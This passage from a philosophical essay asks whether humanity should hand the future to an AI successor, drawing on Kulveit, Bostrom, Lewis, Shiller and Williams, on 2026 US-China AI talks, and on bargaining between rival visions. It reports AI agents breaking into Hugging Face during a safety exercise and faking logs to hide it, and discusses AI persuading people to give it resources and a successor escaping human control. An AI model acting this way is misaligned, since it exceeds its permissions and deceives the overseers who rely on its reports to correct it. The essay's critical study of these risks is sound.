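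If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Workers will lose their wages, and with them most of their power as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those of oil states, which can often ignore the public because they don't depend on its taxes.

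Kulveit and colleagues think that if governments tried to correct the economy, perhaps by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, they could make things worse in another way. People would depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on their taxes, so it would gain power over them and they would lose their power over it. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

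People might live well for a long time during this process. In the milder version, they stay rich but matter less and less to what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

In either version, the AI systems would have become humanity's successor. But nobody would have designed that successor as a whole or asked whether it deserved that role. Each company would have bought the software that suited it. This is also a problem for Sutton's condition, since every purchase could have been voluntary.

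The argument is a warning about incentives, not a forecast with dates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for important work, people would keep the leverage this gives them.

Competitive pressure can also be resisted. Factories that employed children once had lower costs, and governments ended much of the practice by making every factory follow the same law. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those governments depended on their citizens, and that each government will now fear falling behind other countries. This reply has some force, but it applies most strongly late in the process. Governments that acted while they still needed their citizens would be in much the same position as those that banned child labour. Kulveit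 and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, though they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone able to build a successor cared only about the common good, so that competition weren't a problem, one of them might still build it when none of them should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

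"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes an imaginary case in which 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the last thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the temperature drops for everyone. In a real case, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. A landowner called Thomas Austin did so in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm and would give him something to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

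When any one member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely that at least one member is badly mistaken. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The person who bids most for an oil field is often the one who has most overestimated how much oil is in it.

Suppose that 20 groups could each build a successor, that building it would be a mistake, and that each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 per cent. In general, with *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

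| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one acts, if each has a 5 per cent chance of error | The same, if each has a 1 per cent chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

The groups' judgments probably wouldn't be independent. AI companies hire from the same universities and read the same research, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong decision would be back to 5 per cent. But a company that expected to make billions from a successor might misjudge its value more than one time in 20.

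Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The simplest is for the groups to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This could correct some mistakes, but well-informed people often still disagree, and the evidence is sometimes too dangerous to share.

A group could also be warier of its own judgment. Before acting, it would imagine that all the others had considered the same question and decided against acting, then ask whether it would still be confident. In one version of their model, a group that is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever it estimates that the net benefit is positive. If four groups could act, each should wait until its estimate of the net benefit is at least as large as its typical error. This calculation is hard to do outside a model, but a group can easily follow the general advice to be more cautious when others could also act.

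The groups could instead agree to follow a common decision, such as an existing law or a majority vote, even if they privately disagreed with it. In the example above, if the groups' errors are independent, the chance that a majority of the 20 would wrongly favour building is less than one in a billion. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused certain experiments on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on guidelines.

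But a vote among the groups able to build a successor would leave out nearly everyone the successor would affect. It would also be skewed toward building one. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the ability to undertake a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed that ability. A scientist who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build probably doesn't run a company that could build it, so she would have no vote.

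Waiting until everyone agrees isn't a good solution either. If each of 20 groups could veto a good successor and had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 64 per cent. About 60 million people also die every year, and a superintelligence might save some of them if it weren't delayed.

History is also less favourable to caution than one might expect. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a lot of progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against their paper. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that we may remember the successes better, and that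 past societies were perhaps so deferential that a little recklessness did them good.

For a successor, it matters more whether people could reverse the mistake. Nobody has to believe a heretical book, and later readers can decide it was wrong, but people might not be able to remove a successor that turned out badly. So Ellsberg is a poor model for someone deciding whether to build one, even if he was right about the war.

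### A few people designing for everyone

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people have over others. An aeroplane, for example, lets its owner travel, but it also lets him bomb people who don't have one. This is an objection to a view that a group likely to act first might hold, that it should at least design the successor well.

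Lewis thought this was especially clear with power over human nature. A generation that could make its descendants however it liked would leave them weaker than itself. It might give them wonderful machines, but it would also have decided how they would want to use them. Only a few hundred people in that generation would do the planning, and they would rule over the billions who came later, even if humanity seemed to be taking charge of its future.

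Lewis's argument applies directly to any plan for humanity to design its successor, although an artificial successor doesn't quite fit his description. His planners are stronger than the people they shape, whereas a superintelligence would be stronger than its makers, who might lose control of it on the day they switched it on. They would then have used their power over other people only once, but the effects might well be permanent.

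Lewis's second argument was about the planners' motives. He said traditional teachers passed on a morality they thought bound them as well as their pupils, as old birds teach young ones to fly. The planners would see morality as one more thing to engineer. They couldn't use morality to decide which morality to give people, because that was what they were choosing, so they would just follow their impulses.

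Lewis's second argument is less convincing. Someone who thinks morality is a human invention can still love her children and want good things for them. Lewis would say that these feelings are left over from a morality she no longer believes in and that she has no reason to keep them, but she has no reason to get rid of them either. His first argument doesn't depend on the second, and it would hold even if all the planners were perfectly good.

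In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares partly accepted the first argument. He agreed that a small group shouldn't decide how the future goes, but denied that this means nobody should act. He thought that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of advanced AI, but since none exists, whoever happened to be in a position to prevent a catastrophe would have to do so. He also doubted that a committee would do the job well.

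He thinks the group should use its power only to end the immediate danger. It should then leave the larger questions to some process that lets people's values develop, with as little influence from its own opinions as possible. He imagines the Romans fixing their morals in place for the next two thousand years. We would think this a tragedy, and our descendants might think the same if we fixed ours.

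Separating the emergency from the rest of the future is sensible, and it would rule out the worst abuses. If a fire breaks out in a block of flats, a neighbour may break down your door to put it out, but she may not make other changes to your flat once the fire is out. Still, the group would have to choose the process that came next, including who took part in it and whether it could end in replacing humanity. Even leaving the future open is a choice some people would reject. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might object that it leaves room for torture.

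The group would also judge whether there was an emergency. Each of the 20 groups in the earlier example could tell itself that nobody else was going to deal with the problem, so it must. The one that acted would probably be the one that most overestimated the danger of waiting or its own competence. Soares thought the researchers he knew cared about future people and were humble about morality. He may be right about them, but others can't easily check, and the group that gets there first might not be one he knows.

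The best case for such a group is that if somebody is going to act alone anyway, people should prefer a group that means to give the power back. That is a reason to hope the builders are modest, but it doesn't justify letting them start. A group that takes its modesty seriously would submit to outside checks before it had the power, since nobody could make it do so afterwards.

### What rivals agreed on in 2026

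Events in 2026 give some idea of how much restraint is possible without a common decision-maker. By May, Anthropic had withheld a powerful model called Mythos from public release so that hackers couldn't exploit it, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. A company can therefore give up some business for safety. But Anthropic had already built the model, and its decision didn't bind anyone else.

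That month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. They had little trust to build on. In 2024 Xi had agreed with Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little had followed. The White House had recently accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and China had blocked Meta from buying an AI company founded there.

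Some AI systems have caused trouble that no person decided on. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and faked log entries to conceal what they had done. Australian officials have since reported that an agent from OpenAI also got into a government website holding health data.

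In September, Trump and Xi met again in Washington. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

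The channel needs a lot of work before it is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

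The two governments also differ on who should take part. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has talked about narrower subjects, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of biological weapons to terrorists and other groups outside government.

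On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced the start of talks on AI between the US and China. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". If both governments meant that and acted on it, they would be opposing succession, at least by AI.

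So far America and China have agreed to talk to each other and to give warnings, but the terms they have announced don't limit what anyone may build. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. America is ahead in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

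This is weak evidence against Sutton. His first step is still true, but two governments that disagree about almost everything have found a shared interest in avoiding accidents. The warning channel doesn't show whether they could also agree not to build a superintelligence, which is a much harder question. It is also designed for things that go wrong, so if a company deliberately put a well-behaved AI in charge of more and more of the world, there might never be an incident to report.

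## Can a successor be worthy if people disagree about it?

Suppose an AI slowly took charge of the world without incident and then ran it admirably. Some people would call it a worthy successor even if most humans had never wanted one. They think a successor's worth depends on its own qualities, so anyone who rejects a good successor is mistaken.

### An argument for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should eventually let their species die out and leave the planet to artificial creatures with better lives. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

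1. People will be able to build artificial minds with any trait that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love.
2. They will find it fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than humans do, and probably on fewer resources.
4. Resources are limited, so a large human population leaves less for such creatures.
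5. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
6. People should therefore let humanity end and give its resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and argues mostly for the fifth. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own gain, even though the people who suffer from it will owe their existence to our choice (Parfit's non-identity problem). If it is wrong to choose a worse-off population for a small gain, Shiller finds it hard to see why we may pass over a better-off one to avoid a small loss.

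He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. Each generation might be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

Some people object that a perfect life would be shallow. Shiller replies that the builders could include whatever obstacles are good for a creature, and that evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will enjoy being solvent later. Others would rather improve humans, but he says that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed to be repaired. If humans are worth keeping for variety, he thinks small, token communities of them would be enough.

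The fifth premise applies only if living people would lose little. A woman who had hoped for grandchildren might consider human extinction one of the worst things that could happen, even if she lived out her own life comfortably among kind robots. Shiller would attribute much of her view to a bias in favour of her own kind, so his argument depends on whether her attachment to humanity is a bias.

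Voluntary extinction also has a practical problem. If 99 per cent of people stopped having children, the remaining 1 per cent would still number about 83 million. If their population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach the present world total in about 460 years. As long as even a small minority wants to continue, humanity can't die out in the way Shiller describes unless somebody breaks his rule against force or the minority runs short of resources.

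### The point of view of the universe

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton asked people to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He thought the arrival of designed minds was one of the universe's great transitions, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, goes further. Samuel reports in Vox that he describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. According to The Trajectory's summary of its interview with him, Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and machines that design their own successors. He would think it a greater tragedy to waste the chance of a more diverse future than to lose our species.

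The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase more cautiously. In a passage that *Science and Speciesism* quotes, he wrote that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Sidgwick was asking people to be impartial, which doesn't require the universe to have desires. The long series of transitions that may have led from dust to people doesn't show that the next one would be an improvement.

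Impartiality doesn't obviously favour stepping aside either. If machines became conscious, an impartial person would count their good equally with ours. That is a reason to treat them well, but not yet a reason to give them everything, just as having conscious neighbours doesn't oblige you to give them your house. To argue from equal concern to stepping aside, Rees or Sutton would need something like Shiller's claim that the machines would benefit much more from the same resources.

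### What "worthy" could mean

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral claim true, and the answer affects what it means to call a successor worthy.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Realism alone doesn't commit them to favouring machines. Many religious people, for example, are realists who believe that human beings have a dignity no machine could share.

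Constructivists think that moral truths come from a procedure, such as reasoning together under fair conditions. Before that procedure has produced an answer, there may be no fact about whether a successor is worthy. Some try to derive morality from what any rational being must accept, in which case it would bind the successor too. Others start from the values a person already has, so two people could reason perfectly and still reach different answers.

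Subjectivists think worth depends on people's attitudes. On this view, if Daniel Faggella says an AI is worthy, he means something like "I would gladly hand the future to it." His critics can say it isn't worthy, and neither side has to be mistaken.

| View | A successor is worthy if | When two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | It really has the qualities that make a successor good | At least one of them is wrong |
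| Constructivism | People would accept it under the right procedure | The procedure may settle it, or there may be no answer |
| Subjectivism | The person judging it approves of it | Both may be right by their own standards |

### Why being right isn't enough

Realism is the most promising of these views for someone who wants to build a successor despite other people's objections. But even if realism is true and some possible machine deserves to inherit the future, a company acting on this would still have to know which qualities make a successor worthy and that its own machine had them.

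Philosophers agree much more about whether there is a moral truth than about what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But they divided fairly evenly among the three main kinds of ethical theory, which focus on consequences, duties and character. A company that staked the future on any one of these theories would be choosing one that most experts do not favour.

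If people asked a very intelligent AI to settle their disagreement and it argued for its own worthiness, it might be right, but the fact that it had convinced them would be poor evidence of that. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He says some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be much more persuasive.

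Even a company that somehow knew the moral truth would need the authority to act on it. A bystander who correctly identifies a murderer still isn't entitled to lock him up. In 2016 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was planning a way for people around the world to elect representatives to a governing board. In a remark that Torres quotes, he explained that if he weren't involved, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" That question would be just as fair if moral realism were true and the people deciding had the right moral theory.

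We let people break rules to prevent a disaster, but replacing a civilisation that is going reasonably well with one that might go better is closer to dropping gold bars on Shiffrin's islander than to pulling someone out of a burning car. The disaster cases therefore give little support to a realist who argues that authority matters less when the stakes are high enough. A group that acts on its own judgement is also likely to have overestimated the benefits.

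### The human prejudice

In his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued against critics who regard special concern for humans as a prejudice like racism. He thought their view involved "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

The teaching outline *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* gives the example of a human being trapped in a burning building. Hearing that a human being is trapped seems enough by itself to make you want to help, without first asking how intelligent the person is. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Christopher Grau, 2016) explains why Williams didn't think this needed a deeper justification. Our language and culture don't provide one, since we value them largely because they are ours. Insects have amazing abilities too, and no cosmic scale ranks our abilities above theirs.

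Many philosophers value features such as sentience or rationality, whichever species has them. Williams asked why those features and not others. Saying that they matter to us doesn't set them apart, because being human matters to us too. Anyone who says the features are simply better has to explain why, without imagining that they are "being cheered on by the universe". Williams was also unconvinced by the idea of an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering impartially. He thought such an observer would be living in a nightmare and would want to annihilate the planet.

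Williams then imagined that wiser and better aliens arrived and concluded that the universe would improve if we were gone. He suspected that philosophers who had given up any special loyalty to humans might end up collaborating with the aliens. He compared people who resisted to an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against a stronger one. He knew how much violence and lying people have excused with such loyalties, but he thought that loyalty to one's species was an intelligible ethical idea.

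Julian Savulescu, who favours moral enhancement, objects that valuing sentience doesn't require an enchanted universe, because someone can just think that suffering is bad. Grau replies that Williams did not object to people who hold such values and admit that these values are no better grounded than a concern for humanity.

Savulescu seems right that suffering can be bad even if it doesn't matter from a cosmic point of view. Most of us also think that torture would still be bad if we all came to enjoy watching it. It is harder to say that favoring our own species would still be right if we all stopped wanting to. So Williams doesn't refute Shiller, but he does make it harder to dismiss a person who wants humanity to continue, since Shiller also has to stop giving reasons somewhere.

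### Whether partiality is speciesism

Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), though according to *Science and Speciesism* he took the term from Richard Ryder. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes Elon Musk's reply when Larry Page accused him of speciesism: "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

Williams thought there was an important difference between Musk's kind of answer and racism. Racists usually either discriminate without saying why or make up justifications, such as false claims about intelligence. People who give special weight to humans do so openly and generally don't offer a further reason. Savulescu pointed out that a racist could also stop making up justifications and simply say that race matters to him. Grau thinks this misreads Williams, who was describing how these attitudes work in practice and admitted that the difference didn't prove his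 case. But Savulescu's point still holds, because being open about a prejudice doesn't make it acceptable.

Kulveit thinks the charge spreads partly because it borrows the moral force of the fight against racism, so that defending humanity starts to look like bigotry. A reader of his essay objected that it is bad form to explain why your opponents believe something before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar piece about people who worry about AI safety. The reader has a point, since abolitionists were right even though they also gained from their association with other good causes.

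A better reply to the charge is to ask what a preference for humans permits. Parents may love their own children more than other people's and pay for their daughter's piano lessons instead of a stranger's, but they may not steal the stranger's piano. Similarly, partiality might permit people to keep the future for their descendants and decline to create a rival species, but it wouldn't permit them to enslave or torture conscious machines that already existed. Singer mainly objected to the suffering that people inflict on animals for their own convenience, and someone can condemn that without agreeing that humans should make way for anybody.

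The writer who imagined llamas taking over from chimpanzees defends this kind of partiality, preferring humans as one prefers one's own family, without claiming that value depends on human biology. This writer would never sterilise relatives to make room for kinder and cleverer strangers. The comparison is a little unfair to Shiller, because it would be wrong to sterilise anybody's relatives. A closer comparison is a family that decides to have no more children and leaves the house to an admirable stranger. That family does nothing wrong, but it would be strange to tell another family to do the same.

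Stating a preference also can't persuade people who don't share it. If the writer is entitled to prefer humans, a successionist seems equally entitled to prefer machines. Two people with different preferences may need to negotiate more than argue.

### Value to someone, and values of one's own

Samuel, who reported on Faggella's symposium for Vox, objects to the successionists' claim that a more valuable species could replace us by asking to whom it would be more valuable. She thinks that "it's always value to someone", and that we are valuable to ourselves.

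Samuel's principle that value is always value to someone is a good answer to Verdon, because the universe isn't anyone and so can't value intelligence. It is less effective against Shiller, because his artificial creatures would be someone, and their lives would be valuable to them. We still have to decide how much their claims count before they exist, and the principle doesn't settle that. Samuel doesn't want to keep humanity as it is. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and she accepts that people won't look the same in a thousand years. She wants a new humanism that can help us choose which changes to make.

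Constructivists would add that it matters how people come by their values. Suppose a superintelligence correctly predicted the values that humanity would reach after centuries of debate and installed them tomorrow. People would live under rules that made no sense to them, even if their descendants would have written the same rules. Similarly, a pupil who copies the right answer from the back of the book can't defend it or use it on the next problem. A moral realist can accept this too, since people are unlikely to follow a true value for long if they don't understand it.

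Kulveit makes a related point about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so a successor would probably need force or trickery to take it from them. He also says that going extinct would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. This second argument is weaker, because our ancestors also hoped we would keep their religions and kings, and we don't usually think we betrayed them by changing our minds. The first is stronger because the living would have good reason to refuse even a wise and kind successor if it could inherit only by deceiving them.

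### Dividing the future

If people keep disagreeing, they could divide the future instead of looking for one successor. Suppose two groups have 100 units of resources between them. One wants to build artificial minds and the other wants to enhance humans. They can divide the resources evenly or toss a coin for all 100 units.

Whether two groups should split resources or toss a coin for them depends largely on how quickly each group's gains shrink as it gets more. Suppose there are 100 units, and each group values a future at the square root of the resources that go into it. An even split gives each group √50, or about 7.1. A coin toss gives each an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 5 on average. Both should prefer the split, and each would accept as few as 25 units, which are worth 5, instead of tossing the coin.

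If value is instead proportional to resources, the split gives each group 50 for certain and the coin toss gives each 50 on average, so neither group has a reason to prefer one to the other. Some people could easily value resources this way. People who want as many happy minds as possible may think that twice the resources are exactly twice as good, while people who want a pleasant life for everyone they know may feel that a second galaxy adds very little.

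The two kinds of group can still make a deal that both prefer to a coin toss. Suppose the first group's value grows as the square root of the units it receives, and the second's grows in proportion to them. If 36 units go to the first group and 64 to the second, the first gets a value of 6 and the second gets 64. A coin toss for all 100 units would give them expected values of 5 and 50.

A stronger group can gain from sharing too. If two groups are competing for 100 units, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units it gets, a group with a 90 per cent chance of winning everything can expect a value of 9 from fighting, and its rival can expect 1. If the stronger group instead keeps 90 units and gives its rival 10, the values are about 9.5 and 3.2. This split may not be fair, but both groups should prefer it to a fight.

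The split can fail if the groups hate each other's successors. The second group might admire enhanced humans but think that even a few artificial minds would desecrate the world, and the first group might think the same about even a few enhanced humans. In the table below, each group's value is the square root of its own share, minus a fixed amount if the other group's successor exists at all.

| How much each minds the other's successor | Even split | Coin toss for everything | Neither builds |
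|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.1 | 5 | 0 |
| A loss of 6 | 1.1 | 2 | 0 |
| A loss of 12 | −4.9 | −1 | 0 |

If the loss is 6, both groups would rather gamble than share, because sharing guarantees that each must live with what it hates. If the loss is 12, both would rather build nothing. So even groups that want opposite successors can agree to have none, if each would rather give up its own successor than live with the other's.

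It matters that the loss is fixed. If each group minded the other's successor in proportion to its size, the split and the coin toss would produce the same amount of that successor on average, and the split would still be better. So a designer who wanted to know whether people could share the future would need to ask whether they object to the amount of the other successor or to its existing at all.

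### Trading between moral outlooks

Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, described bargains that people can make because they have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals, and Paul cares more about global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives some of her income to fight poverty. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's moral views.

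People who disagree about successors could divide the galaxy between them. Those who want ordinary human life to continue mostly care about the Earth, while those who want an enormous flourishing civilisation mostly care about the rest of the galaxy, which has more than a hundred billion other stars. The first group could keep the solar system and let the second send its successors elsewhere, so that each would get nearly all of what it wanted.

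Ord thought trust was the main difficulty. Victoria has to be able to tell that Paul isn't secretly eating bacon and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A bargain about the galaxy would be harder to check and have to last much longer. If the successors grew powerful on their distant worlds and came back, the people who had kept the solar system might have no way to hold them to the agreement.

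William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, that trade on this scale could make the future much better even if few people start out with the right values. But it works only if power is spread widely enough that people need to bargain, and threats could ruin it. A group that knew how much its rivals hated suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless they gave up more of their share. In the table, the group that could most convincingly pretend to want a hateful successor would have the most bargaining power. A good agreement would therefore have to rule out threats before it divided anything.

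Some people would refuse a trade even without threats. Someone who thinks a certain treatment of conscious minds is torture will still object if it happens in another galaxy, and won't accept a planet full of happy people as compensation. Everyone would need to agree on at least a few limits that applied everywhere.

### Whether a successor would keep humans around

All these bargains assume that the weaker party survives. Torres doesn't think it would, because humans would be useless to posthumans in science, business and politics but would keep using resources that posthumans thought they could put to better use. Torres asks why anyone would expect humans to persist for more than "a brief moment".

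Being useless isn't enough to get you killed, though. Most countries spend a lot on people too old or ill to work, because other people love them and the law gives them rights. So Torres's conclusion follows for a successor that cares about nothing except output, but not for every possible successor.

A successor that spread through the solar system would also give up very little by keeping humans, since the Earth receives less than one-billionth of the Sun's light. But Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune would be about $77, and that this doesn't mean he will give you $77 if you ask. A successor would still need a reason to spare humans, such as caring about them at least a little.

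*Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to a future superintelligence, suggests a reason for the successor to spare humanity. The successor will know much more later, and it might discover that humanity was worth keeping. If it has destroyed humanity by then, it can't undo that. This is sensible advice, but it may not protect many people. The successor could keep most of its options open by storing records of our DNA and culture and keeping a few hundred humans in a reserve.

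Kindness might not protect many people either. Shiller means well, but he would settle for a token number of humans. Torres reports that Yudkowsky once wondered whether humans were too sad in some ways to keep around. A successor that cared deeply about well-being might conclude that they are, and gently encourage people to have fewer children. Coexistence would then end after a few centuries without any violence.

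Several successors might be safer than one, because a system that protected them from one another could also protect humans. A successor that expected to be the weakest one day would want a rule against robbing the weak. But groups often apply such rules only to themselves. The citizens of ancient Athens had rights against one another but kept slaves. The rules would need to cover humans from the beginning, while humans still had something to bargain with.

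Torres's prediction is therefore too confident, but it shows that an agreement to coexist can't rest on goodwill alone once one side is unable to enforce it. People who want coexistence would need to build concern for humans into the successor and have a way to check that this concern lasts. Sutton or Verdon would likely point out that these people would also be designing a successor to serve their own preferences.

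### What a right to refuse would have to include

Coexistence might give everyone the right to refuse to merge with a machine or live under an AI. Teslo complains that even optimistic visions of life with superintelligence leave people little room for self-determination, and a right to refuse would give them some.

For the right to be worth anything, people who used it would need land, an income and medical care that didn't depend on changing their minds. They would also need protection from the side effects of other people's choices. An Amish farmer in Pennsylvania can live without a car, but he still has to share the roads with cars and relies on the state to enforce laws against drunk driving.

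Children make the right to live as an ordinary human much harder to define. The right would end with the death of the person who held it unless she could also have ordinary children. But people in the successor's society might think it cruel to deliberately have a child who would age and die. Savulescu's principle, which asks parents to select the child they expect to have the best life, already lends some support to that view, and Torres says that Yudkowsky has compared keeping biological humans in existence in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child.

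Both sides would claim to be protecting the child. A compromise might let parents raise ordinary children but give the children enough education to understand their choice and a real chance to leave when they grow up. Strict communities would dislike losing some of their children, and people who thought ordinary life was cruel would dislike that others stayed.

### Steps that people can take back

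Another way to live with disagreement is to avoid steps that can't be undone. A government might let an AI run the electricity grid for five years, after which its authority would lapse unless voters renewed it. If people instead had to organise a vote to take power back, the AI would keep it whenever they were busy or divided.

Handing over a job can become permanent even if the law allows it to be reversed. After 20 years, the engineers who knew how to run the grid would have retired, and nobody would have trained new ones. To keep the handover reversible, the government would have to go on paying people to learn a job they might never do, and governments tend to cut that kind of expense.

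Creating conscious successors is harder to reverse than handing over jobs. A company can withdraw software that doesn't feel anything, but to reverse the creation of a conscious population, people would have to kill it or at least stop it from growing. If the successors had a right to live, creating them would be irreversible from the moment they existed. People could experiment with machines in government fairly safely as long as the machines couldn't suffer, but Shiller and Faggella want successors that it would be wrong to switch off.

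### A long reflection

Ord has also suggested a much longer delay. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposed that once humanity has made itself reasonably safe from extinction, it should spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irrevocable. He called this the Long Reflection. Kulveit wants something similar. He accepts that a future humanity might decide to hand over to a successor, but thinks people could first become much wiser, individually and together, and that a handover then would be very different from one that competition had forced on them.

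Robin Hanson thinks the Long Reflection is a terrible idea. Somebody would need enormous power over the world to stop everyone from taking irreversible steps for centuries, and they might not give that power up. People also learn a lot about what they value by trying things. A society that only discussed the future might become more cautious and more uniform without becoming wiser.

Hanson's objection is strong against a reflection that stopped all change, but Ord's purpose doesn't require that. People could go on inventing medicines, founding communities and changing their governments, and hold back only from a few steps, such as creating a species that could overpower them. Preventing even those steps would take an authority with real power, though much less than it would need to stop all change.

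A long reflection might also end without agreement. On the realist view, people who reason well should eventually move towards the truth, but subjectivism and some versions of constructivism give no reason to expect this. Centuries of discussion might then leave humanity with the same groups as before, each with better arguments. The groups would at least know which disagreements remained, and could use this to decide what to trade.

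### Whether keeping options open is neutral

Waiting, taking reversible steps and dividing the future all keep options open. Recommending them still takes a side, because keeping options open is itself a value, and some people put other things first. The Builder with a fatal illness is running out of time for the option that matters most to them. Some religious people think God has already settled what humans are, so they see nothing to keep open. Someone who believes that today's AIs are conscious and miserable would think it cruel to let them suffer through a century of human deliberation.

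People with very different aims still have reason to want more time. This includes people who want as many good lives as possible, who might seem to have the most to lose from delay. Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Astronomical Waste* that, for them, lowering the risk of losing the future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The number is so large because the universe will last for billions of years, so a late start would lose only a small part of what a failure would lose entirely. A Builder who accepted this would join a Preserver in opposing a hasty launch.

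They might be agreeing for incompatible reasons. Each may support a period of reflection because it is sure of winning the argument, and at least one of them is mistaken. The agreement between the two faiths to switch on a superintelligence was similarly misleading. But someone who loses an argument can go on arguing, while the losing faith would have to live under the machine it had helped switch on.

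Waiting would also be harder on the Builders, because delay suits the Preservers. In return, the Preservers could offer the Builders money for research into cures, or a firm claim on distant stars if the reflection ends without agreement. They could also accept a date for reviewing the question, so that they couldn't win just by prolonging the discussion.
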